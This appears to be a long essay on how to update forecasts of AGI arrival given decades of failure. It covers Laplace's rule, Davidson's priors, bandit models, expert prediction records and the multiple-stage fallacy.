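Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Whenever v is 1, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is exactly 50%. Giving the first trial a 1/300 chance of success therefore means believing that the project had an even chance of taking more than about three centuries.

The table shows the effect of 64 failed years on forecasters with different starting points, all with one virtual success. The second column gives the chance each forecaster would initially have assigned to 64 straight failures.

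| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 straight failures | Yearly chance after them | Success within 16 years, judged at the start | Success within 16 years, judged after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5% | 1/66 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 1/114 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 1/164 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 1/364 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 1/1,064 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The same 64 years of failure divide the first forecaster's yearly chance by 33 but reduce the 1/300 forecaster's by less than a fifth. In every row except the top one, the fraction of the original yearly chance that remains almost equals the fraction in the second column. For example, a forecaster who thought 64 years of failure was 82% likely keeps 82% of their original yearly chance. With one virtual success, a forecaster can therefore estimate the size of the update from how likely so long a wait seemed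 at the start.

More virtual successes represent more confidence about the problem's difficulty, so failures lower the estimate more slowly. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the yearly chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. With a very large number, the estimate hardly changes, much as failures don't change the odds on the 20-sided die. Davidson prefers values between a half and one. He thinks the estimate falls too little with ten, because a century of failure has only about a 37% chance if the true chance is 1% a year, and so should lower the estimate noticeably.

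The forecaster must also decide which year to start counting failures from. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%, but this gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, starting in 5000 BC gave 4% to 5%.

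The last choice is what to count as a trial. Counting calendar years gives a decade with a hundred researchers the same weight as a decade with a hundred thousand. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years AI researchers had worked, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system. Both quantities had been growing fast and he expected this to continue, so many such trials would take place between 2020 and 2036. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing, although the last figure also gave weight to a later start date.

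### The 8% forecast and its limits

Davidson combined these versions, with an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He published the estimate in March 2021, and it is now mainly of historical interest. He wanted to work out what someone might reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and were told each year how much effort was going into AI research and whether AGI had arrived, but not what AI systems could do. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar years as trials, five more years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/369, whatever abilities AI gained in those years.

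Other forecasters of the time who did use such information mostly expected AGI sooner. Epoch AI's later review of AI forecasts put the median date from Davidson's model after 2100. The five judgment-based forecasts in the review had medians from 2039 to 2060.

Epoch AI's main criticism was that the framework "leans very heavily on the first-trial probability", which comes from a subjective choice of comparable cases. Davidson's own numbers support this. With calendar years as trials, lowering the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/3,000 cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 0.5%. Varying the number of virtual successes within the range he thinks reasonable changes that chance by at most a few percentage points. Yet there is little evidence for any particular first-trial probability. The cases he considered most relevant were 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached,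 in a median time of 75 years. He acknowledges that this list leaves out fields that failed.

The criticism also applies to sceptics who argue from how long AGI has taken. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is "not strong evidence" that it is unlikely by 2036. In his framework, a forecast much below 5% has to come mostly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief may be right, but the decades of failure provide little support for it.

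He also concedes that the framework assumes every trial has the same chance of success, which makes AGI more likely to have first arrived in 1957 than in any later year. This is plainly wrong for a goal that needed better computers first. However, a version that requires several achievements avoids this problem and gives similar figures for 2036.

### A method that may never work

Laplace's rule is also awkward for research because it gives no weight to the chance of success being exactly zero. Under the rule, the chance can be very small, but success is still certain if the trials go on for long enough. J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different rule. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, it gives a positive probability to universal generalisations, which include "every attempt will fail". That could be true of any single method, even when the problem has a solution.

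*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a simple model of this situation. A player divides time between two options, called arms after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The safe arm pays a known amount, and the risky arm is either good or bad. A good risky arm pays out at random moments, at a known average rate, and a bad one never pays. One of the paper's examples is a new drug that may be better than the existing one or may be useless. The first success proves that the risky arm is good, and until then the player becomes steadily more pessimistic about it.

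If the player believes with probability p that the arm is good, and a good arm produces successes at a rate λ, then in a short time dt without a success the belief falls by

λp(1 − p)dt.

A method that works has a probability of e^(−λt) of producing nothing for t years, while a method that doesn't work is certain to produce nothing. After t years of failure, the odds that the method works are therefore multiplied by the likelihood ratio, e^(−λt).

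Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure a method works and expects a working method to succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year. A working method would have an e^(−1), or 0.37, chance of producing nothing in five years. Five years without success therefore lower the odds that the method works from 4:1 to about 1.5:1, and the forecaster's confidence from 80% to just under 60%. The chance of a success in the following year falls from 14.5% to 10.8%. Confidence falls to 35% after ten years without success and to 7% after twenty. A forecaster who was equally sure of the method but expected a rate of only 0.02 a year would still be 78% sure after five years without success, because even a working method would probably have produced nothing in that time.

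The rate also depends on how many teams are trying. In the model, every player's arm is of the same type and the players see one another's results, so two teams failing for five years lower the belief as much as one team failing for ten. If nobody is trying, the belief doesn't change. Counting calendar years since an idea first appeared therefore overstates the evidence against it if research stopped for much of that time.

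Researchers can also give up on a method that still has a fair chance of working. Suppose that the safe arm pays 1 a year, a good risky arm pays 2 a year on average, and the player discounts future income at 5% a year. By Keller and colleagues' formula, a lone player who starts out 80% confident that the risky arm is good, and expects successes at a rate of 0.2 a year if it is, gives up after about 15 years without one, when that confidence has fallen to one in six. Quitting is then the right decision, even though one in six methods abandoned at that point would have worked. When several players can learn from one another's attempts, the problem gets worse, because each would like the others to pay for the experiments, and together they try less than they should. So a field's decision to drop a method is weaker evidence against it than it may appear.

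### The same five years in four searches

Four hypothetical forecasters illustrate how much depends on the kind of search. Each gives a different problem a 10% chance of being solved next year. The first knows that the rate is a steady 10% a year. The second, like Falk's searcher, has eight equally likely options and an 80% chance that one of them works. The third does not know how hard the problem is, and uses a first-trial probability of 1/10 and one virtual success. The fourth relies on a method that has a 50% chance of working at all and, if it works, a 20% chance of succeeding in any given year. Five years then pass without a solution, and the second forecaster eliminates one option each year.

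| Kind of search | Chance for next year, at the start | Chance for next year, after five blank years | Chance of ever succeeding, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, steady rate | 10% | 10% | 100%, 100% |
| Eight options, perhaps none right | 10% | 20% | 80%, 60% |
| Unknown difficulty | 10% | 6.7% | 100%, 100% |
| A method that may never work | 10% | 4.9% | 50%, 25% |

All four forecasters began with the same number and saw the same five years of failure, but the chance for the next year has doubled in one case and halved in another. So two people who disagree about what a failed decade shows may agree on the starting odds and differ only in how they picture the search. They can make progress by asking whether each failure eliminated an option, how many options remain, and whether the attempts so far were good enough to have found the answer.

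Most unsolved prerequisites are closest to the last two rows, since nobody knows how hard they are and a favoured method may be a dead end. For those, the size of the update depends mostly on how strongly one had expected success by now. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Suppose the problem was either easy, with a 90% chance of a champion in any ten years, or hard, with a 10% chance. Someone as confident as Simon might have put 80% on easy, which gives a 74% chance of a champion by 1967. After ten years without one, that person should have put the chance for the next ten years at 35%. Someone who had put only 2% on easy would have started with a 12% chance and lowered it to 10%.

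Similarly, decades without AGI are a strong objection to anyone who was sure in 1956 that it would come quickly, but a weak one to a forecaster who expected a long wait from the beginning and so had already allowed for most of those years.

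## When a lack of visible progress means little

Sceptics who cite an unsolved prerequisite often add that nobody is getting closer to solving it. A lack of progress is different evidence from the number of years the problem has gone unsolved, since researchers can make progress for a decade before they reach a solution. How much weight it should get depends on what a forecaster would expect to see if a solution were near.

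Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will solve a problem within five years, then searches the literature and finds no partial results. In this field, partial results appear 30% of the time when a solution is near and 10% of the time when it is not, so an empty search has a 70% chance in the first case and a 90% chance in the second. The odds of a solution within five years fall from 1:4 to 7:36, which lowers the forecast only to about 16%. If partial results appeared 90% of the time when a solution was near, an empty search would have only a 10% chance in that case, and the forecast would fall to about 3%.

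With the 30% figure, finding a partial result would have raised the forecast to 43%. A lack of good news changes a forecast little when such news is rare, even though getting it can change the forecast a great deal.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) separates problems that need "grind", meaning a lot of labour and money, from problems that need a new insight. Grind usually produces partial results along the way, so their absence is informative, but an insight can come without any. In the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that all of them would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He thought none would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The transcendence proof came within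 a few years, as a 2013 essay for MIRI recounts, and Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis came last, with the AI-assisted proof of November 2026 that Inc. Russia reported, so the order was the reverse of what Hilbert expected.

### Little effort, secret work and short searches

A lack of partial results, like a run of failed years, is weak evidence if few people have been trying. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple neural networks could do. Funding for neural networks then shrank to almost nothing, according to a history quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Neural networks had a poor record over the following years partly because few people worked on them, and they later supplied the scoring method that Go programs had lacked.

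However, neglect doesn't make an early solution more likely. If nobody is working on a problem, a forecaster should start with a low probability that it will be solved soon, and raise that probability if serious effort begins.

Secrecy also weakens the evidence. In the field where partial results appear 90% of the time when a solution is near, suppose there is an even chance that the leading teams keep their results secret. A search would then find nothing 55% of the time if a solution is near and 95% of the time if it isn't, so an empty search lowers the forecast from 20% to about 13%, not to 3%. *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), an essay on famous wrong predictions, argues that AI research was far more open than the wartime work on nuclear weapons. A commenter replied that what matters is how open the labs are just before a major advance, when they may be less open.

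The search may also cover too short a period. Suppose that a field near a solution publishes one partial result a year on average, and a field far from one publishes one every five years. If a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that a field is near a solution, three months without a result should lower it to 17%, a year to 10%, and three years to about 2%.

### Tests and scores that hide gains

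Tests that record only success or failure on a whole task can hide steady improvement. Suppose a system must get all ten steps of a task right. If the steps are independent and the system has the same chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
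| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten steps, someone who looks only at finished tasks will see almost no change while the system's reliability on each step rises from 50% to 70%, and then a sudden jump as it rises further. Scoring the steps separately would reveal the earlier gains, but it can also overstate progress. If nine steps reach 99% and the tenth stays at 5%, the average is about 90%, but the system finishes fewer than one task in twenty. In that case the flat result on the whole task is the better guide, because the one weak step makes most attempts fail.

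According to the essay for MIRI, a useful substitute for a pass-or-fail test must therefore change predictably enough to extrapolate, and a particular score on it must reliably mean that the technology has arrived. Chess strength met both conditions for the goal of beating the world champion. In 2013, the essay's author knew of no such measure for human-level AI.

Steady proportional growth can also look like no progress. Suppose a score starts at 0.5% and doubles every year. After three years it is only 4%, and the rise is barely visible on an ordinary chart. Someone who assumes the score will keep rising by 3.5 points every three years will expect it to take about 50 more years to reach 64%. If the doubling continues, it will take four. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says his own AI forecasts were too slow partly because he had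 not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

A low score is not evidence that proportional growth is under way, though. On a test with a hundred questions, a rise from two right answers to four could easily be luck, and a score that stays at zero has no growth rate. A forecaster needs several rises in a row or a larger test before assuming that kind of growth.

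### Problems that drop off the list

A field's list of unsolved problems can stay the same length through years of rapid progress, because researchers remove problems as they solve them and add new ones as they notice them. People often judge a field by its current list, and can therefore miss that progress.

A field might start with a list of twenty unsolved problems, ten easy ones that each have a 20% chance of being solved in any given year and ten hard ones that each have a 2% chance. After ten years, researchers would have solved about nine of the easy problems and two of the hard ones. If they had also added eleven new problems, the list would again have twenty entries. Someone who compared only its length then and now would miss that the field had solved more than half of the original problems.

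The optimist should not expect researchers to solve the nine remaining problems as quickly. Eight of them are hard, and their average hazard rate is about 4%, compared with 11% for the original twenty. Researchers solved 54% of the original list in the first decade, but on average they will solve only about a quarter of the remaining problems in the next. An old list is therefore the best evidence of a field's past productivity, but forecasters should give a problem that has long remained unsolved a lower hazard rate than the field's record suggests.

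The solved problems are an unrepresentative sample too. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that machines' first impressive achievements will be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When a program succeeds at one of these tasks, observers learn partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than they thought. He learned more about AI from AlphaGo's win than from Deep Blue's, because AlphaGo used more general methods.

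### Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument

The title of "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms work mainly by making it socially safe to leave, and he argued that nothing will do the same for AGI because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is close.

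In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a breakthrough looks decades away to most experts until shortly before it comes. He cites the aviation pioneer Wilbur Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who both badly misjudged how near their own successes were. One reason he gives is that an expert who says "fifty years" often means "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before. Another is that the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most experts know less than that team. Experts also judge difficulty by their present tools, which improve. In machine learning, he estimated, one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier.

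In terms of Bayes' rule, Yudkowsky is saying that expert pessimism has a likelihood ratio close to one. Suppose most experts see no way forward 90% of the time when a solution is less than five years off, and 95% of the time when it is further away. Their pessimism should then lower a 20% forecast of a solution within five years only to 19%. It is weak evidence of a long wait, but it is not evidence of a short one, and Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the wait was at least that long.

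Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of AI and thought AGI was further off than he did, replied under the essay that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. Secret research could always be far ahead of published research, but she doubted it because new papers from leading conferences surprised her about as often by how little researchers could do as by how much. If hidden work were well ahead, she thought, she would not see that balance unless the people hiding it were unusually strategic. Her reply is a good argument against a large hidden lead, but a weaker one against the possibility that someone will soon have an idea nobody has had yet.

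*Failures in technology forecasting* objects that someone looking for expert blunders would find a few striking ones whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The historical cases therefore do little to show how reliable experts are. Yudkowsky's own kind of reasoning supports this objection, since the cases also have a likelihood ratio close to one. A fair test would need a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, including those that experts correctly called distant.

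A commenter on that essay defended the examples by arguing that if history contains only about a hundred technologies of the greatest importance, and two of them surprised almost everyone, then such surprises happen at least 2% of the time. That rate is enough to show that expert consensus cannot rule out an early arrival, but not that experts are usually surprised, which a likelihood ratio near one requires. Yudkowsky's explanations for why experts misjudge how far off a technology is support his view better than his examples do.

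### Forecasts that never change

Any reason for discounting a lack of progress can become an excuse. A forecaster who always blames secrecy, poor tests or too little effort can go on indefinitely predicting that the technology is twenty years away.

A forecast whose median is always twenty years away assumes that the technology, if it hasn't already arrived, has about a 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Under that forecast, the chance of sixty years without success, as from 1960 to 2020, is one in eight. That is not enough to prove the forecast wrong. But anyone who was at all unsure of the annual chance should have lowered their estimate of it over time, unless other news, such as faster computers or more researchers, made up for each year of failure. To justify an unchanged forecast, a forecaster should be able to identify that news.

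Checking whether a forecaster ignores failed predictions requires a series of dated forecasts by the same person or group, each giving probabilities for the same clearly defined event. If the predicted date moves back by about a year every year and the forecaster offers no new evidence to explain it, the failures aren't changing the forecaster's estimate of the time remaining. The record should also include forecasts of nearer events, since those can fail soon enough for the forecaster to learn from them.

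Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. It is equally fair to ask optimists what they confidently expect to see within two years and what they will conclude if they don't see it.

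### What studies of AI predictions found

A popular joke is that human-level AI is always twenty or thirty years away. The thirty-year version is called Platt's Law, after Charles Platt. Matthew Barnett checked the joke by fitting trend lines to a collection of published predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, which describes his check, concludes that the average predicted date had moved forward by roughly one year per year since 1960, but that this was not clearly true after 1980.

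Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. About 36% put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers, and suggested that experts do badly because they get no feedback on such forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not whether they were an expert, and both accepted the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, 54% of those by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The tendency to predict a date about twenty years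 away therefore seems real, but it is much stronger among people who chose to work on AGI.

The failed predictions are also a misleading sample, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out. By 2012, a ten-year prediction made in 1990 had failed, while a fifty-year prediction made then could not yet have failed. A fairer comparison found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI's arrival similarly far ahead. This is some evidence that forecasters were not responding to events, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) calls it weak. A reasonable forecaster's estimate of the remaining wait can stay the same after years without arrival, for example if they believe the technology has a known, constant chance of arriving each year.

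Published predictions also make the field look more optimistic than it was. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser cites, 27% of computer scientists working in or near AI expected human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% correctly expected them to take more than 50. He also found that many researchers became more cautious after their early hopes failed, and that later writers exaggerated some of the hype. Minsky denied making the most famous prediction attributed to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years.

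A repeated forecast of "a few decades" is also not necessarily wrong. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky defends the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky argues that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, his median at the time, Moravec did much better than the many people who thought it too remote to consider. This is a fair defence of Moravec's range, but it would not excuse someone who had kept predicting since 1988 that AI was 22 years away.

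Forecasts of narrower achievements are easier to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for a set of milestones and found that six forecasts were too early and six too late, with no consistent bias.

Long-range forecasts have also begun to shorten. In the large survey of AI researchers, the median expected wait for machines that outdo people at every task was 38 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in December 2024. The wait would have stayed the same if forecasters had simply been repeating a fixed number.

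## Several unsolved problems at once

Sceptics usually cite several unsolved problems. Together, these lower a forecast much more than any one of them does, because researchers have to solve every true prerequisite before the technology can exist. How far the forecast should fall depends on whether researchers can work on the problems at the same time and whether the problems are hard for the same reasons.

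### Problems in parallel and in sequence

Suppose a technology has three unsolved prerequisites, each of which takes ten years to solve on average. The chance of solving one at any moment doesn't depend on how long researchers have already worked on it. Researchers then have just under a 10% chance of solving a given problem in a year, and a 63% chance (1 − e^(−1)) of solving it within ten years.

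If separate teams start on all three today, and success on one makes no difference to the others, the chance that they finish the list within ten years is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%. But the problems may form a chain, in which nobody can start on the second until somebody has solved the first, or on the third until somebody has solved the second. The chance is then only 8%. Ten years of work along the chain produce one solution on average, and the chance of getting at least three is

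1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + ½),

where the terms in brackets cover the cases of no solutions, one and two.

| Unsolved problems | All solved in 10 years, in parallel | All solved in 10 years, in sequence | All solved in 30 years, in parallel | All solved in 30 years, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 40% | 26% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% | 86% | 58% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% | 77% | 18% |

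The average wait is also shorter when teams work on the three problems in parallel. The first solution takes three years and four months on average, the second another five years, and the third another ten. The total is a little over 18 years, compared with 30 for the chain. After solving two of the three problems, a field working in parallel has covered less than half of its average total wait, while a field working through a chain has covered two thirds.

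When problems form a chain, years in which nobody could start on the third problem are not evidence that it is hard. A forecaster who counts those years as failed attempts will set the problem's hazard rate too low, and one who forgets that work on it cannot start yet will put the arrival date too early. Real lists mix chains with problems that can be worked on in parallel, so it helps to ask whether anyone could work on each problem today.

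### Davidson's conjunctive model

The three problems above had known rates, but real problems don't. Davidson built a conjunctive model of AGI, in which researchers must solve several separate problems and the forecaster is unsure how hard each one is. He gave each problem its own first-trial probability and lowered its yearly chance of being solved after each year of failure, as he had done for AGI as a whole.

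When several problems must all be solved, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. In this model, 1957 is therefore no longer the most likely year for AGI to have arrived. Davidson finds this more natural, since AGI seems to have had a better chance in 1970 than in 1957.

He then held the chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research at 25% and varied the number of problems. Matching that figure requires a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a single problem, 1/60 each for three, and 1/17 each for ten. Longer lists raise the forecast for 2036 slightly, from 4.2% with one problem to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because they move probability from the early decades, which have already passed, to later ones. The pattern was stronger when he made the problems sequential.

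These forecasts use very little information about the list of problems. Davidson assumed only that at least one was still open in 2020, so there might have been only one left. The results are very different when the forecaster knows that several are left. In an appendix, Davidson supposed that each remaining problem had gone unsolved for 64 years and applied Laplace's rule of succession to each.

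| Independent problems still open | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All solved by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| All solved by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

If the problems are independent, their chances of being solved multiply. A single problem has a 20% chance of being solved within 16 years, so the chance of solving three in that time is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Adding problems lowers the chance for 2120 much more slowly, since even a hard problem has a fair chance of being solved in a century. With five open problems, the chance is about one in 3,000 by 2036 and one in 12 by 2120. A list of independent problems is therefore a strong argument against an early date and a much weaker one against arrival within a century.

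### Independence and shared difficulty

Davidson calls the assumption of independence "aggressive" because it ignores what success on some problems suggests about the others. Suppose researchers have solved 997 of an original 1,000 problems. Under independence, each of the remaining three still has 64 failures against it, so the forecast for 2036 is 0.8%, the same as if the list had only ever contained those three. Most people would expect a field with that record to solve the last three fairly soon.

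They would be assuming shared difficulty, meaning a common cause that makes several problems hard or easy together. At the extreme, one idea would solve everything that remains, so three entries on the list would be a single problem, and the chance of solving them by 2036 would go back up to 20%. Something like this happened with AlphaGo, which judged Go positions with a kind of neural network that researchers had developed for recognising images, so progress on one supposed obstacle to AI was progress on another.

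A forecaster can also take a position between the extremes. Someone who thinks three open problems have a 25% chance of sharing one solution and are otherwise independent would forecast 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.8%, or 5.6%. The possibility of a shared solution contributes 5 of those 5.6 percentage points. Two people who agree about each problem separately can therefore differ sevenfold about all three if one of them gives no weight to a shared solution.

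Often the problems share only the field's general level of difficulty, and each needs its own solution. The forecast can then be lower than it would be if the problems were independent. Suppose each open problem has a 5% chance of being solved each year in an easy field and a 0.5% chance in a hard one. A forecaster initially considers the two kinds of field equally likely, and 64 years later three problems remain. The chance that researchers solve all three in the next 16 years depends on what happened to the other problems on the original list.

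| What the forecaster assumes | Chance of solving the last three within 16 years |
|---|---|
| Each problem is easy or hard independently of the others | 0.1% |
| Shared difficulty, and these three were the whole list | 0.05% |
| Shared difficulty, and researchers have solved 7 of 10 | 8% |
| Shared difficulty, and researchers have solved 17 of 20 | 18% |

If the problems are related and the field has solved nothing, each failure counts against all three, and the forecast is even lower than if they were independent. If the field has solved most of its list, the successes show that the field is probably easy. A connection between the problems is therefore a reason for optimism only after someone has solved a few of them.

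The record can also show whether the problems are related. Under Laplace's rule, a problem has a 1/65 chance of going unsolved for 64 years. The chance that three independent problems all do so is 1/65³, or about one in 275,000. If one idea would solve all three, the chance is 1/65, which is 4,225 times higher. Someone who initially gave a shared solution a 1% probability should therefore raise it to about 98%.

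This update holds only if the three problems were the whole list from the start. Under Laplace's rule, about 15 of 1,000 independent problems would still be open after 64 years, so finding a few unsolved would not be surprising. The factor of 4,225 also depends on Laplace's rule making such a long failure very unlikely. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, each problem has an 82% chance of lasting 64 years, and the joint failure is only about 1.5 times more probable under a shared solution, which makes it weak evidence that the problems are related.

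The assumption about independence matters even more with that lower starting chance. Three problems have a 4.2% chance of all being solved by 2036 if they share one solution, but less than 0.01% if they are independent. The forecaster can't use the years of failure to choose between these figures, and has to examine whether the same missing tool, theory or amount of computing power is holding back all three problems.

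### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nobody disputes the arithmetic of lists. For three steps that all have to happen,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Yudkowsky argues that people who use this formula still tend to get answers that are much too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, which the American election forecaster Nate Silver published in August 2015. Silver listed what Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the gathering of delegates, and the final contest at the party convention. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gives a 1/64 chance of surviving them all, which Silver rounded to 2%, but Trump won the nomination the next year.

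Yudkowsky, as quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), says the probability of each stage should be conditional on passing the earlier ones. The probability for the fifth stage should be Trump's chance of passing it in a world where he has already passed four. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver used his existing picture of Trump for every stage. He adds that people who know the rule still break it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through one.

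A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Trump's support is a passing fad, in which case he has a 45% chance of surviving each stage, and a 10% chance that it is solid, in which case he has a 92% chance. His chance at the first stage is then 50%, the same as in Silver's forecast. But each survival makes solid support more likely, so his chances at the six stages are 50%, 54%, 60%, 68%, 76% and 83%. His chance of surviving all six is nearly 7%, about four times the 1/64 he would have with a 50% chance at every stage.

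Another complaint is that a list may leave out alternatives, so the outcome can happen even if some step on the list fails. Yudkowsky did not think this had hurt Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere. It matters for technology whenever researchers can bypass a supposed prerequisite. If three problems each have a 30% chance of being solved and all three are necessary, the technology has a 2.7% chance of arriving. That chance rises to 13% if each problem is only 70% likely to be necessary and other routes would be ready in time.

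Yudkowsky also thinks people prefer middling probabilities. If an outcome that is really 90% likely is split into ten steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 99%. A cautious person who never goes above 90% will get at most 35% for the outcome, or 12% with twenty steps. Anyone can therefore make an outcome look improbable by listing more steps and asking the audience to estimate each one, and Yudkowsky points out that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to do so.

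Small errors in the same direction also compound. If each of ten estimates is a tenth too low, their product is about a third of what it should be. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but one person's estimates usually come from a single outlook, and a pessimistic outlook lowers all of them.

### Defences of multiplying

Kaufman, a programmer, had good reason to reply, because Yudkowsky had called one of his forecasts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In that forecast, Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that a company would freeze his body after death and somebody would later revive him. He multiplied together his chances of avoiding each thing that could go wrong.

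He answers that he did use conditional probabilities, and had said so in a footnote. For instance, he estimated the probability that his cryonics company would fail given that society had not collapsed. In picturing the later world, he gave little weight to the risk that simulating a frozen brain would cost too much, because he expected computers to be very cheap by the time anybody could do it. He saw one main path to revival, and gave thawing and repairing the body itself less than a 0.1% chance because the protective chemicals are so toxic.

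He concedes more about middling numbers. His first version had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He denies being a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

Kaufman also objects, fairly, that two examples are too few to reject a method. Silver's forecast is weak evidence by itself, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Kaufman's example of multiplying working well is the conversion funnel, a standard tool in online business. A company estimates what fraction of visitors will look at a product, what fraction of those will put it in a basket, and so on to payment, then multiplies the fractions. He says this does much better than directly guessing what fraction of visitors will buy.

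Multiplying works for the funnel because every stage is necessary and every fraction is measured. Nobody pays without reaching the payment page. The company measures each fraction among people who got through the stage before, so the fractions are already conditional and nobody has to imagine the earlier stages succeeding. The data come from thousands of visitors. A forecaster of an unprecedented technology can at best know that every stage is necessary, and has no such measurements. The funnel supports the formula, which Yudkowsky never attacked, but doesn't answer his doubts about guessed probabilities.

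The doubt about conditions seems to matter most for technology. Missing alternatives are less of a problem when the goal includes every step by definition, as when a machine must be able to do every job. But it is always hard to estimate the chance of step five on the assumption that steps one to four have succeeded against one's expectations. If they have, some rival forecaster who thought the early steps were easy has been right four times in a row. The sensible response is to move towards that person's estimate for step five, even without understanding the reasons behind it. Few people who write down a list of steps do this, because they are arguing against the rival's view.

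A forecaster can at least check for this problem by estimating two neighbouring steps as one and comparing the result with the product of their separate estimates. Kaufman gives an example of the same inconsistency in reverse. Someone who puts 50% on a war, 50% on a war with Russia and 50% on a war with China has contradicted themselves, unless they think war could come only with both at once. If the merged and separate estimates disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the forecaster knows which steps to re-examine.

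### Lists of routes

Optimists can make the opposite mistake by listing ways something could happen. If ten independent routes to a technology each seem to have a 10% chance of being ready in time, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. At 5% each, it is still 40%. A cautious person hesitates to give any serious proposal less than a few percent, so a long enough list of proposals makes success look nearly certain.

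Ignoring shared difficulty is the mistake here too, but correcting it now lowers the forecast. If all ten routes depend on one unsolved problem that has a 20% chance of being solved in time, the forecast cannot exceed 20%, however many routes are added. People rarely calculate the combined probability of the routes. They more often say that there are many possible routes to the technology and let the audience infer that success is likely, which makes the error harder to catch than in a sceptic's list that gives a probability for each step.

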